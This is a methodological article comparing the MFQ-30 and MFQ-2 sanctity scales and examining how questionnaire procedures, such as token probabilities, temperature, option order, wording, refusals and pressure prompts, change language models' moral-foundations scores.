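| God | 1 item | None | None |
| The body as sacred | None | 1 item | Only through its violation, as in the morgue |
| Naturalness | 1 item, on unnatural acts | 1 item, on medicines | Not directly |
| Foul language | None | 1 item | None |
| Purity and decency in general | 1 item | None | None |

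Half of the MFQ-2 sanctity score comes from items about sex, compared with a sixth of the MFQ-30 score. Items about disgust make up a third of the MFQ-30 score, but the MFQ-2 has no item specifically about disgust, even though the foundation originated in disgust according to the theory.

Atari and colleagues started with 19 candidate sanctity items, which are listed in their supplementary materials. These include statements that nature is sacred, that it is a virtue to keep one's impulses in check, that drinking alcohol "pollutes your soul", and that it bothers the respondent when people do disgusting things. None of these four reached the final questionnaire. A climber who is outraged by bolts in a mountain therefore has no item on which to express that outrage. Dropping the item on impulses also removed temperance, which is part of what Bai and colleagues mean by sanctity.

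### One respondent, two scores

Marta, an invented respondent, is an atheist who inspects restaurant kitchens. She thinks disgusting behaviour is wrong whether or not it hurts anyone, and she distrusts anything artificial. She doesn't care who sleeps with whom, or how people talk. She fills in both questionnaires on the same afternoon.

| MFQ-30 item | Rating, 0–5 | MFQ-2 item | Rating, 1–5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
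| Purity and decency | 4 | Body as a temple | 3 |
| Something disgusting | 5 | Chastity | 1 |
| God's approval | 0 | Foul language | 1 |
| Disgusting but harmless acts | 5 | Harmless fetish | 2 |
| Unnatural acts | 4 | Natural medicines | 4 |
| Chastity | 1 | Virginity until marriage | 1 |
| **Average** | **3.17** | **Average** | **2.00** |

The averages are not directly comparable, because the scales start at different numbers. A simple conversion is to subtract the lowest possible score and divide by the range. Marta is 3.17 / 5 = 63% of the way up the MFQ-30 scale, and (2.00 − 1) / 4 = 25% of the way up the MFQ-2 scale. With the same views, she looks fairly concerned with sanctity on the MFQ-30 and largely indifferent to it on the MFQ-2.

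Even after this conversion, the scores are less comparable than they look, because MFQ-30 respondents rate how much they agree with a statement, while MFQ-2 respondents rate how well it describes them. On the MFQ-30, someone with no view about chastity would probably choose a 2 or a 3, between disagreement and agreement, while someone who thinks chastity is a harmful ideal would choose 0. On the MFQ-2, both would choose 1, because the statement describes neither of them.

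Most people's two scores are closer together than Marta's. Atari and colleagues gave both questionnaires to 1,410 people, 82% of them American, and the sanctity scores correlated at 0.76, which means they share about 58% of their variance (0.76 squared). That is fairly high for two measures of the same thing, but a researcher could still get a different result by switching questionnaires.

### Do the sanctity items belong together?

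Psychologists judge the reliability of a scale partly by its internal consistency, which is how closely people's answers to its items go together. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. For *k* items with equal variances and an average correlation of *r̄*,

α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄).

By convention, an alpha of 0.70 is adequate. *The Effect of Moral Congruence of Calls to Action* lists reported MFQ-30 alphas of 0.69 for care, 0.65 for fairness, 0.71 for loyalty, 0.74 for authority and 0.84 for sanctity. With six items, an alpha of 0.84 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.47 between items, and 0.65 to about 0.24. *Moral "foundations" as the product of motivated social cognition* found an alpha of 0.83 for sanctity in an online sample. In the Polish study, the alphas for care and fairness were only 0.61 and 0.56.

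The people who answered both questionnaires for Atari and colleagues allow a direct comparison.

| Scale | Alpha, MFQ-30 | Alpha, MFQ-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Care | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Fairness | 0.67 | Equality 0.87, proportionality 0.78 |
| Loyalty | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Authority | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Sanctity | 0.87 | 0.86 |

The revision made the care scale much more consistent but did not improve the consistency of the sanctity scale, which was already the highest. Atari and colleagues used a related measure, omega, across the 19 countries. Sanctity had the lowest average omega of the six scales, at 0.82, but its values were adequate in every country, ranging from 0.73 in Japan to 0.87 in the United Arab Emirates.

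High consistency does not show that sanctity is a single moral concern. Answers about God, chastity and unnatural acts would also correlate if they all came from a religious upbringing. Some of the consistency may come from people who agree with whatever they read, because agreement raises the score on every MFQ-2 item. The candidate items included a reverse-worded one, that there is "nothing sacred" about the human body, but Atari and colleagues dropped it. Indiscriminate agreement might help explain an odd result in their data, where people with higher sanctity scores also scored higher on a psychopathy scale (r = 0.43). Equality scores also correlated positively with psychopathy (r = 0.32).

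Factor analysis gives a more detailed picture than alpha. It treats a person's rating of an item as the result of an unobserved quantity, called a factor, plus whatever is peculiar to that item:

x = ν + λη + ε.

Here *x* is the rating, *η* is the person's level on the factor, and *ε* is everything else that affects the answer. The loading, *λ*, is how strongly the rating depends on the factor. The intercept, *ν*, is the average rating from people at the factor's zero point, which the researcher sets. With several factors, each item has a loading on each of them, and in a good scale an item loads high on its own factor and low on the rest.

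Across the 19 countries, the chastity item had a loading of 0.84 on the sanctity factor, the virginity item 0.79 and the fetish item 0.48. The items on foul language (0.29), natural medicines (0.25) and the body as a temple (0.21) fell below 0.30, the conventional minimum. The temple item, the only one that mentions the sacred, loaded more strongly on authority (0.37). The factor that Atari and colleagues call purity is therefore mainly about sexual restraint. The scoring rule gives all six items equal weight, so half of the score comes from items that are only weakly related to the factor.

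Atari and colleagues used judgment as well as statistics to choose items. In an earlier round in India, the United States and Iran, they found loadings of 0.43 for the item on disgusting acts, 0.50 for unnatural acts, 0.52 for alcohol and 0.42 for the temple item. They kept the temple item and dropped the other three, partly because they wanted items that covered a range of topics without repetition. That aim was reasonable, but another team could have used the same data to build a sanctity scale that included disgust.

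In the 2011 data, a five-factor model of the MFQ-30 fitted better than a model with one or two factors, and researchers in several countries have since found the same. In all of those studies, though, the five-factor model fell short of the usual standards for fit. Harper and Rhodes (2021) could not reproduce the five factors in the United Kingdom and suggested two, compassion and traditionalism. MFQ-2 scores explained more of the variance in 30 other measures, such as empathy, religiosity and political orientation, than MFQ-30 scores did (37% on average, compared with 30%).

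### Can researchers compare scores across countries?

Egyptians averaged 4.19 on the MFQ-2 sanctity scale and the Irish 2.51. To conclude that Egyptians care more about sanctity, a researcher has to assume that an Egyptian and an Irish person who care about it equally would give the same ratings. Psychologists call this property measurement invariance and usually test for it in three steps.

Researchers first test for configural invariance, which holds if the same items belong to the same factors in every group. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, so that a given difference in concern for sanctity changes an item's rating by the same amount in every group. Scalar invariance requires equal intercepts as well, and researchers can safely compare group averages only if it holds.

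Suppose that people in two countries care about sanctity equally, but preachers in one of them often call the body a temple. Because the phrase is familiar, people there rate that item 1.2 points higher, which raises the item's intercept by the same amount. The sanctity score averages six items, so the country's average rises by 1.2 / 6 = 0.2, even though its people care no more about sanctity. That is larger than the gap between Belgium (3.01) and Switzerland (2.95) in the MFQ-2 data.

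Researchers disagree about how well the MFQ-30 meets these requirements. Iurino and Saucier (2020) tested its 20-item short form in 27 countries and concluded that it lacked the invariance needed to compare them. Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz (2019) tested the short form in 30 societies and reached a more favourable conclusion in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*.

The two results can be reconciled. Doğruyol and colleagues sorted societies into WEIRD and non-WEIRD, a split that Atari and colleagues criticize because societies differ by degrees. Pooling many countries can also hide differences between them. More importantly, five factors can appear everywhere while loadings and intercepts vary. That would be consistent with the theory's list of foundations, but it would not justify ranking countries by their scores. In Iran, Atari, Graham and Dehghani (2020) found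 that the MFQ-30 failed even at the configural step. They also had trouble translating the item about unnatural acts.

Atari and colleagues report strong evidence of configural invariance for the MFQ-2. On one measure of fit, the comparative fit index, the model with the same six factors in every country scored 0.896, just under the 0.90 that psychologists commonly treat as the minimum. To compare averages, they used a newer technique called alignment, which lets loadings and intercepts differ between countries. It finds the solution in which as few of them as possible differ by much, and a scale passes if no more than 25% do.

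Five of the six scales passed, with between 5.3% (care) and 24.6% (loyalty) of their intercepts differing, but sanctity failed at 39.5%, or about 45 of its 114 intercepts (six items in 19 countries). Atari and colleagues attribute most of these differences to Argentina and Chile, but by their own count those two countries account for only ten of the 45. The temple item had an unusual intercept in ten countries, more than any other item.

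Atari and colleagues therefore advise caution when comparing groups on sanctity. The same caution applies to the correlation of 0.43 between sanctity scores and a country's cultural distance from the United States. Small gaps between countries mean much less than large ones, such as the gap between Egypt and Ireland, which is unlikely to come from the wording of a few items. The differences between intercepts were not enormous, and the summary measure of their agreement was 0.989 out of a possible 1.

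Japan's sanctity average, 2.63, is close to Ireland's, but Japanese respondents gave low ratings on every scale. Their care average was 3.03, only 0.40 above their sanctity average, while the Irish care average was 4.01, which is 1.50 above sanctity. If Japanese respondents simply avoid high ratings, sanctity may be a larger part of their morality than the raw score indicates.

### The item about God

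Measurement invariance can also fail within a country. Davis, Dooley and colleagues (2017) reported that the MFQ-30 sanctity scale does not work the same way for religious and non-religious people. The item about God's approval is an obvious possible cause. Marta will rate it 0 however strongly she feels about filth, so she cannot score above 25 / 6 = 4.17. If she became a believer and rated it 5, her score would rise from 3.17 to 4.00 with her other answers unchanged. Crone and Laham (2022) argued that the item serves as a proxy for religious identity.

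In another 2022 paper, Crone raised the deeper worry that if impurity is whatever God disapproves of, it could include charging interest or failing to fight for one's religion. Sanctity would then no longer be a concern with any particular kind of act.

Atari and colleagues left God out of the MFQ-2 and say that its sanctity score is free of this confound. The score still tracks religion closely. It correlated at 0.72 with a separate measure of religiosity but only 0.40 with sensitivity to disgust. Across the 19 countries, Muslims averaged 3.94 on sanctity, Christians 3.21 and people with no religion 2.45.

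Atari and colleagues regard this as a real connection between religion and sanctity. They may be right, and the connection is at least no longer built into the questionnaire. But two of the six items are about premarital chastity, which Islam and Christianity both teach. A devout person who agrees with those items might be reporting an intuition about purity or repeating a rule learned in childhood, and the rating would be the same either way.

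### Five foundations and six scales

The sanctity scale has six items on both questionnaires, so researchers can compute it the same way. But the MFQ-2 replaces the fairness scale with separate scales for equality and proportionality. Researchers who start from the five-foundation list and test with the MFQ-2, as Bai and colleagues did with language models, have to decide how to handle those two scales.

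Averaging the equality and proportionality scores into a single fairness score hides the disagreement that led Atari and colleagues to separate the two scales. A strict egalitarian who rates every equality item 5 and every proportionality item 1 gets a fairness score of 3. So does a strict meritocrat who does the reverse, and so does a person who rates everything 3.

To get the highest possible fairness score, a model would have to agree completely both that people should share rewards equally "even if some worked harder" and that hard workers should end up with more money. A model that answers consistently cannot get that score, so a lower score for fairness than for sanctity might reflect the test rather than the method of elicitation.

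In people, the two scales are nearly unrelated. They correlated at 0.21 on average across the 19 countries, from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates, and at 0.02 in the mostly American sample. In that sample, the old fairness score correlated at 0.33 with equality and 0.20 with proportionality. If the two new scales have the same spread, the correlation between old fairness and their average is

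(0.33 + 0.20) / √(2 + 2 × 0.02) ≈ 0.37.

The old fairness scale correlated more strongly than that with the new care scale, at 0.45. A researcher could use the equality scale alone, which is closer to the old scale because some of the old items were about equal outcomes. But "fairness" would then mean something that many conservatives reject, since people on the right scored lower on equality and higher on proportionality in the 19-country data.

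The choice also affects how the foundations are grouped into individualizing and binding. In the American data, equality clustered with care, while proportionality clustered with loyalty, authority and sanctity. A researcher who counts proportionality as individualizing because it used to be part of fairness separates it from the scales it clustered with. The grouping may not hold across countries, since in most of the 19 countries all six scales formed a single cluster, and in Peru sanctity was paired with equality.

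Overall averages also shift because the MFQ-30 has five scales and the MFQ-2 has six. Sanctity makes up a fifth of the MFQ-30 average. In the MFQ-2 average, it makes up a sixth, and the two scales that replaced fairness together make up a third. A researcher can avoid most of these problems by reporting all six scores separately and making no claim about fairness as a whole.

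## How is a questionnaire put to a language model, and how much does the procedure change the score?

A person fills in a questionnaire by marking a rating for each statement, but a language model returns text, so researchers have to decide how to present the statements and how to turn the replies into ratings. Psychologists wrote no rules for this, so researchers have made up their own. Some of their choices change a model's answers by more than the typical difference between people's answers in different countries.

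### Getting a rating out of a model

The simplest procedure is to show the model an item and the scale, ask for a number, and have a program find the number in the reply. Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, began this way with six small open models. NorMistral, a Norwegian model, wrote prose instead of a number, and Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the same digit for most items. Putting the whole questionnaire in one prompt worked worse. Only Google's Gemma 4 gave usable answers with the scale in both directions, but it answered only 27 of the 32 items with the scale in one direction and 19 with it reversed.

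Most researchers give a model the questionnaire more than once. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (Aksoy, 2024) ran the MFQ-2 on four models 100 times in each of eight languages and averaged the ratings. *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) used 50 runs for each combination of model and culture.

Researchers who can see the token probabilities don't need to sample at all. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, ended each prompt with "Answer:" and read off how likely each answer option was to come next. They ignored all other tokens and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. For a rating scale, the result can be reduced to a single number, the expected rating:

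expected rating = Σₖ k × p(k) / Σₖ p(k).

Here *p(k)* is the probability that the next token is the rating *k*, and both sums run over all the ratings on the scale.

Take the MFQ-30 item that people should not do disgusting things even if no one is harmed, and suppose that a model gives these probabilities:

| Next token | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Anything else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
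| Probability | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The expected rating is (0.03 + 0.10 + 0.30 + 1.00 + 1.00) / 0.90 = 2.43 / 0.90 = 2.70.

The most likely rating, however, is 0. A researcher who reports the most common answer, as Abdulhai and colleagues did, would probably conclude that this model strongly rejects the item, although 61% of its ratings would be 3 or higher. The conclusion might also change from one batch of 50 answers to the next, since 4 is almost as likely as 0. The expected rating is more stable, but 2.70 suggests no strong view either way, when the model's ratings are split between strong disagreement and agreement. The six probabilities are more informative than either summary.

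Andersen and Dichas point out that the average of many sampled ratings converges on the expected rating, but this is true only if the program samples from the model's unadjusted probabilities. Many programs adjust them with a setting called temperature, *T*, which raises each probability to the power 1/*T* before rescaling, so a low temperature favours the likeliest tokens. At a temperature of 0.2, the average in the example falls from 2.70 to 2.02. At zero, the program always picks the likeliest token, so the rating is always 0.

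The expected rating is calculated only from the probability a model assigns to valid ratings, so a model that would begin "As an AI, I don't have opinions" 99 times out of 100 still gets a score from the remaining 1%. Andersen and Dichas switched to token probabilities partly because NorMistral did not produce digits, and the method gave it scores that looked human. On their 1-to-6 scale, a model that spreads its probability evenly across the ratings has an expected rating of 3.5 on every item, or 21 for the six items in a foundation. That is close to the Norwegian respondents' averages of 20.0 for sanctity, 21.6 for loyalty and 22.0 for authority.

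Among the Norwegian respondents, 92.2% passed both of the questionnaire's catch items. Three of the six models had at most a 37% chance of passing, and Andersen and Dichas excluded them from the main comparison.

Token probabilities are harder to use with models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The first token is not a rating, and the probabilities of the ratings depend on which reasoning the model sampled.

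### Agreeing, choosing and writing

*MoralBench* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives models two choice tasks instead of asking them for ratings. In the first, a model agrees or disagrees with a statement that people rated *H* on average, out of 5. It scores *H* if it agrees and 5 − *H* if it disagrees. In the second, it chooses the more moral of two statements and gets a point if people rated that statement higher.

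Under the first rule, a model can get a higher sanctity score by endorsing less of sanctity. People rated the item about disgusting acts 3.23 on average and the item about unnatural acts 2.15. A model that agrees with both scores 3.23 + 2.15 = 5.38, while a model that agrees with the first and rejects the second scores 3.23 + 2.85 = 6.08. MoralBench therefore measures how closely a model agrees with the average respondent, and its scores are not comparable with human scores on the MFQ-30.

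On the questionnaire items, LLaMA-2 had the highest sanctity score of the five models in the first task, 11.1, and the lowest in the second, 0.0, where the others scored between 1.2 and 2.0. Ji and colleagues suspect that models which do well only on the first task have learned to recognize keywords without grasping the moral principles behind them. A model could also do poorly on the second task because it agrees with both statements but ranks them differently from the average person, or because it tends to pick whichever statement comes first, or second.

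*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) controls for that habit by presenting each pair of vignettes in both orders. The model answers with a single token indicating which situation is morally worse. These choices can show whether a model treats sanctity violations as worse than, say, disloyalty, but not how severely it would rate either, because a model that rates both as serious and one that rates both as minor could make the same choices.

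Forced choice can also produce a preference that disappears when the model is given a neutral option. An earlier study reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) repeated the comparison for 11 countries. GPT-4o again favoured some countries on a four-point scale without a neutral option. On a five-point scale with a neutral option, it chose "no preference" in every comparison. This undermines the claim that the forced ranking reveals a deep bias, though GPT-4o may still have a leaning and have learned that "no preference" is the acceptable answer. The MFQ-30 has six options and also lacks a midpoint. The MFQ-2 has one, but its label is "moderately describes me", which isn't neutral.

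Researchers can also let the model write freely and classify the text afterwards. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, did this with the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, an online quiz that places people on an economic and a social scale. They asked Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, both long outdated, to write texts such as blog posts that took a clear stance on each proposition. GPT-4 then classified each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither. Its labels matched human labels in at least 99% of a sample of 200 texts, so classification errors explain little of the results. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the propositions when it had to pick an option but mostly disagreed with them when it wrote freely. Mistral 7B did the same on 23.

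### Wording

Röttger and colleagues also tested ten versions of the multiple-choice prompt that differed only in the opening question, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition" or "What is your view". Across these versions, Mistral gave contradictory answers on 14 of the 62 propositions and GPT-3.5 on 23. One of GPT-3.5's 23, that sex outside marriage is usually immoral, is close to sanctity. The model agreed with it when the question used the word "thoughts" and disagreed when it used "view".

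Both models still scored as left-wing and libertarian under every wording, although their positions moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a 2024 study by David Rozado as finding that models' political leanings keep the same direction across different questionnaires. Rewording a questionnaire may therefore change a model's exact sanctity score, such as 2.7, but still leave it below the model's care score.

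Andersen and Dichas found a similar pattern with a smaller change to the prompt. They varied the word or phrase just before the answer, such as the Norwegian for "Answer:" or "Number:". The scores shifted, but the order of the five foundations stayed much the same, with sanctity moving by about one place in one model. This is weak support for trusting the order, because they tested only two models and both had failed the catch items.

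### Option order and scale labels

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a US Census Bureau survey on topics such as sex, income and health insurance. All the models were substantially biased in how often they chose the option labelled "A", whatever it stood for. To remove the effect of order, the researchers shuffled the options many times and averaged the results. The base models' answers were then almost evenly spread across the options on every question. Instruction-tuned models' answers varied more, but even for GPT-4 they were closer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

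A language model has no sex or health insurance, so evenly spread answers are perhaps the best it can give to questions about them, and it might still have a clear leaning on chastity. But in three opinion surveys, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models most resembled whichever groups of people had the most evenly spread answers. This largely explained which groups earlier researchers had thought the models represented.

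Newer models have the same problem. Khan and colleagues put 180 opinion questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three other large models. They reversed the order of the options and, separately, switched between asking for a number and asking for the option's text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in their human data. On the MFQ-2's five-point scale, a shift of 0.114 would be about 0.46 points, several times the gap between Belgium and Switzerland on sanctity.

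In a separate task, the same models compared job applicants' cover letters written to express different cultural values. Asking the models for reasons before the rating significantly changed the result for three of the six cultural dimensions. The number of points on the scale (four, five or six) also had small effects.

Andersen and Dichas reversed the labels of the MFQ-30 scale, so that 1 meant the strongest agreement instead of the weakest, and converted the answers back before scoring. They compared each model with the Norwegian respondents using the squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to differences in directions where the respondents vary little. Reversing the labels cut this distance from 5.42 to 2.80 for Gemma 4 and from 8.98 to 4.42 for Qwen3-14B. A third model, Qwen3-8B, had a 99% chance of passing the catch items with the usual labels and a 30% chance with the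 reversed ones, so it was apparently responding to the digits rather than their meanings.

Andersen and Dichas cannot tell which direction gives the truer profile, and report the average of the two. Averaging removes the bias only if it is equally strong in both directions. They also ran each condition only once, and their models were small enough to run on a single laptop chip, so these figures may not apply to the large models behind commercial chatbots.

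### Agreement and social desirability

Agreement raises the score on every sanctity item in both questionnaires, so a model that tends to agree with whatever it reads will look concerned with sanctity. Röttger and colleagues' results fit such a tendency. Whenever a model's majority answer differed between the two formats, the model agreed in multiple choice and disagreed in its written answers. But the researchers also noticed a general tendency to disagree in written answers, so the bias may lie partly there.

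Psychologists usually deal with agreement bias by adding reversed items. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 5, a model's unbiased ratings would be 2 for a sanctity item and 3 for the opposite statement, and agreement bias adds 0.5 to both. The model answers 2.5 and 3.5. Reverse scoring changes the second answer to 5 − 3.5 = 1.5, and the average of 2.5 and 1.5 is 2, the unbiased rating. Neither questionnaire, as published, allows this correction for sanctity.

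Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) tested for it with 100 items measuring the Big Five personality traits. They started a new conversation for each batch of items and varied the batch size from 1 to 20. With larger batches, GPT-4 scored higher on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and lower on neuroticism. The average change was 0.82 points on a five-point scale, or 1.20 standard deviations of human scores. Increasing the batch size from 1 to 10 shifted Llama 3's scores by 0.98 standard deviations and the older Llama 2's by only 0.18.

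This is probably because several items together reveal what kind of test it is. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey from five random items more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality survey had about the same effect on its answers as showing it five items at once.

When Salecha and colleagues reversed every item, the shift fell from 1.22 standard deviations to 0.54, so agreement bias may explain some of the shift but not all of it. GPT-4's neuroticism score also fell as its scores on the other traits rose, which should not have happened if the model had only been agreeing more.

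It is hard to guess whether a bias toward answers that make a good impression would raise or lower sanctity scores. Almost everyone would rather seem conscientious than neurotic, but praising virginity until marriage makes a good impression in some circles and a bad one in others. A model might score higher on the item about the body as a temple and lower on the one about a harmless fetish, leaving its average unchanged. Researchers who present the items one at a time may still get different scores from those who present all 36 together.

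### Refusals

Older chatbots often did not choose an answer to such questions. Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the Political Compass propositions with the four answer options but did not insist that they pick one. Four models never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant, a version of Mistral 7B, gave one only 75.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion, 63 argued for both sides, and only 6 declined to answer.

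Researchers add pressure to the prompt to get models to choose an answer. Röttger and colleagues tried instructions that ended in "or I will lose my job", and then added that the user's grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 gave valid answers to at least 80.6% of the propositions under any pressure, the Llama 2 models stopped cooperating when the threats were added, and the pressure barely affected GPT-4. If a model takes a side only under pressure, that answer is poor evidence of how it would respond to an ordinary user.

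Aksoy's instructions banned apologies, disclaimers and words such as "cannot", "unable" and "however". They also banned "any negative sentences on the subject of the prompt". The lowest rating on the MFQ-2, "does not describe me at all", is itself a negative sentence, so this rule may have discouraged low scores.

Newer models refuse less. *MOSAIC* (Coppolillo and Ferrara, 2026) reports valid answers to nearly all of more than 600 questions and dilemmas from Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B. Occasional refusals can still change the score on a scale with only six items. Suppose a model rates four of the MFQ-2 sanctity items 4, 3, 3 and 2, and declines to answer the items on virginity and a sexual fetish. Its average is 3.00 if the researcher leaves those two out and 2.33 if they are counted as 1. Invalid answers were also a problem in Nunes and colleagues' study of moral hypocrisy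 in language models.

### Questionnaire text in the training data

The MFQ-30 dates from 2008, and many websites and papers reproduce its items and scoring key. Models' training data very probably includes this material, along with many studies of who scores high on which foundation. A model could therefore recognize the test, as GPT-4 recognized the personality survey, or give the answers a typical respondent would give.

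Rewording the items is only a partial check, because a paraphrase does not hide what the test is about. Salecha and colleagues found a similar bias with paraphrased items, so the model was not just recalling answers to particular sentences. They suspect that other questionnaires as popular as the Big Five would show the same bias. For sanctity, researchers could try the 13 candidate items that Atari and colleagues wrote and then dropped, which are also public but discussed on far fewer pages.

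### A hundred repeats of one prompt

Repeating a prompt 100 times gives a precise estimate of how the model answers that prompt. It gives no information about how the model would answer a slightly different one. Let σₑ be the spread of scores between repeats of the same prompt, and σ_w the spread between equally good wordings. If a researcher uses *m* wordings and repeats each *n* times, the variance of the average is

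σ_w² / m + σₑ² / (m n).

Repeating a single wording reduces only the error from variation between runs. Suppose the standard deviation is σₑ = 0.8 between repeats of the same wording and σ_w = 0.4 between the average scores of different wordings. After 100 repeats of one wording, the researcher would report a standard error of 0.8 / √100 = 0.08, while the real uncertainty is √(0.16 + 0.0064) ≈ 0.41. Repeating ten wordings ten times each also takes 100 runs, but reduces the uncertainty to √(0.016 + 0.0064) ≈ 0.15.

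Significance tests are subject to the same error if they treat every repeat as a separate respondent. Aksoy reports that the language of the questionnaire affected scores on all six foundations, with p-values below 0.001. Each language had only one translation of the instructions, so the tests cannot separate the effect of Arabic, for instance, from that of the particular Arabic wording.

*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) uses separate measures for how stable a model's MFQ ratings are and how much they change when the prompt assigns different personas. A measure of sensitivity to wording could work the same way.

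Even very stable answers may not mean what they would in a person. Coppolillo and Ferrara ran the MFQ-2 five times on each of their three models, and the standard deviation of the total score never exceeded 1.4. Yet the models' equality scores correlated negatively with their egalitarianism scores on another questionnaire, although the two scales are supposed to measure nearly the same thing. This is limited evidence, because each model hardly varied between runs and the correlation therefore depends mostly on differences between only three models. It is still a reason not to treat repeatability as evidence that the test works.

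### What a study needs to report

Papers often omit details that readers need to check how a questionnaire was given. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 12 papers that gave language models the Political Compass Test. Eight did not report settings such as temperature, and only three tested robustness beyond repeating the same prompt. Some reported forcing the model to choose an answer but did not publish the instruction.

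A reader can interpret a sanctity score only if the study gives the exact model version, the questionnaire version and the full prompt, including any instruction that pushes the model to answer. The study should also give the temperature and say whether the model saw the items one at a time or all together, and whether the score is a most common rating, an average or an expected rating. It should report the result for each of the six items and, if the questionnaire has catch items, how the model did on them. It should also report the share of refusals or the probability that fell outside the scale, and how the researcher scored missing answers.

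Researchers should also report the range of scores across several wordings and both directions of the scale. Khan and colleagues recommend registering the design in advance, so that researchers cannot pick the most striking version afterwards. A report of "Sanctity 2.7 out of 5" could describe almost any model. Adding "between 2.2 and 3.1 across ten wordings and both scale directions, with 98% of the probability on valid ratings" makes it a description of how one model answers one questionnaire, which another researcher could check.

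## How do language models score on sanctity by default?

A sanctity score can be low compared with the middle of the scale, the same respondent's care score, or the scores people usually get, and any of these can be true without the others. For example, the 1,282 Norwegians whom Andersen and Dichas compared with their models averaged 20.0 on a sanctity scale that runs from 6 to 36, with a midpoint of 21. They scored 5 to 7 points lower on sanctity, loyalty and authority than on care and fairness, or about one point per item. A model with this profile would match the Norwegian average, even though its sanctity score would be below the midpoint and well below its care score.

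As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published moral foundations scores for the newest flagship models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4. The most recent scores are for older models by the same companies.

### Ratings of general statements

*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on the MFQ-30 and six other psychological questionnaires in April 2026. Each model answered every questionnaire five times in English and five times in Chinese, with one item per conversation and instructions to answer as an AI. On average, the models scored below the midpoint on sanctity and above it on care and fairness. Sanctity was among the six dimensions furthest below the midpoint across all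 seven questionnaires, along with sadistic impulses and support for social dominance.

Shao and colleagues allowed a model up to five attempts at a question if it refused or gave an unusable reply, but 117 of the 540 sanctity ratings (21.67%) were still missing. They averaged the remaining ratings, so skipping an item can change a model's score. For example, if a model gives five sanctity items an average rating of 2.4 and would rate the item about God's approval 0, it scores 2.4 if it declines that item and 2.0 if it answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored relatively high on sanctity, but it also left 37.81% of all items unanswered, more than any other model, so its score may depend on which items it skipped.

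Shao and colleagues repeated the tests in June with reworded instructions, and the MFQ-30 ratings changed more than those on any other questionnaire. They did not compare the models' MFQ-30 scores with people's.

The three older models that Coppolillo and Ferrara tested with the MFQ-2 all scored high on care, loyalty and proportionality. The researchers did not single out sanctity as high.

In *AI Through the Human Lens*, Kundu and Goswami (2025) got quite different results with 360 new questions. They wanted questions that the models could not have seen in training. The set had 60 questions for each of the five foundations and 60 for liberty, which some versions of the theory add as a sixth. On a scale from 0 to 5, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 3.300 on sanctity, DeepSeek V3 averaged 2.933 and Mixtral 8x22B averaged 3.683. All three scores are above the midpoint of 2.5, and Llama and Mixtral scored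 higher on sanctity than on care.

Kundu and Goswami also gave 60 of the questions to 52 people, who averaged 2.6 on sanctity. The models averaged between 3.1 and 3.6 on the same questions. This is the clearest evidence that models can score higher than people on sanctity, but the human scores are strange. The 52 people scored highest on authority (3.3) and lowest on fairness and liberty (both 2.3), whereas the Norwegians scored much lower on authority than on fairness. Either the 52 were an unusual group or the new questions do not measure what the MFQ-30 measures.

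### Judgements of particular acts

Models seem to give sanctity more weight when they judge particular acts. In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026) gave 90 of the Moral Foundations Vignettes to six chatbots through their public websites, five times each in different random orders. On a scale from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong), DeepSeek V3 gave the sanctity vignettes an average of 2.92, Mistral 2.74, Grok 3 2.58 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 2.36. Gemini's average for care was slightly lower, at 2.31, and Mistral's averages for sanctity and fairness were almost equal. Grok's and Mistral's most common rating for sanctity vignettes was "extremely wrong".

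Across the six chatbots, fairness violations had the highest average rating, 2.86, and loyalty violations the lowest, 1.50. Oliver and colleagues report a significant difference between sanctity and loyalty but list none between sanctity and care. All six chatbots rated care and fairness violations, taken together, as worse than violations of the three binding foundations. The difference for Gemini was 0.59, even though it rated sanctity scenes no more leniently than care scenes. Much of that difference comes from its low loyalty average of 1.42, so a model can have a low binding average and still score high on sanctity.

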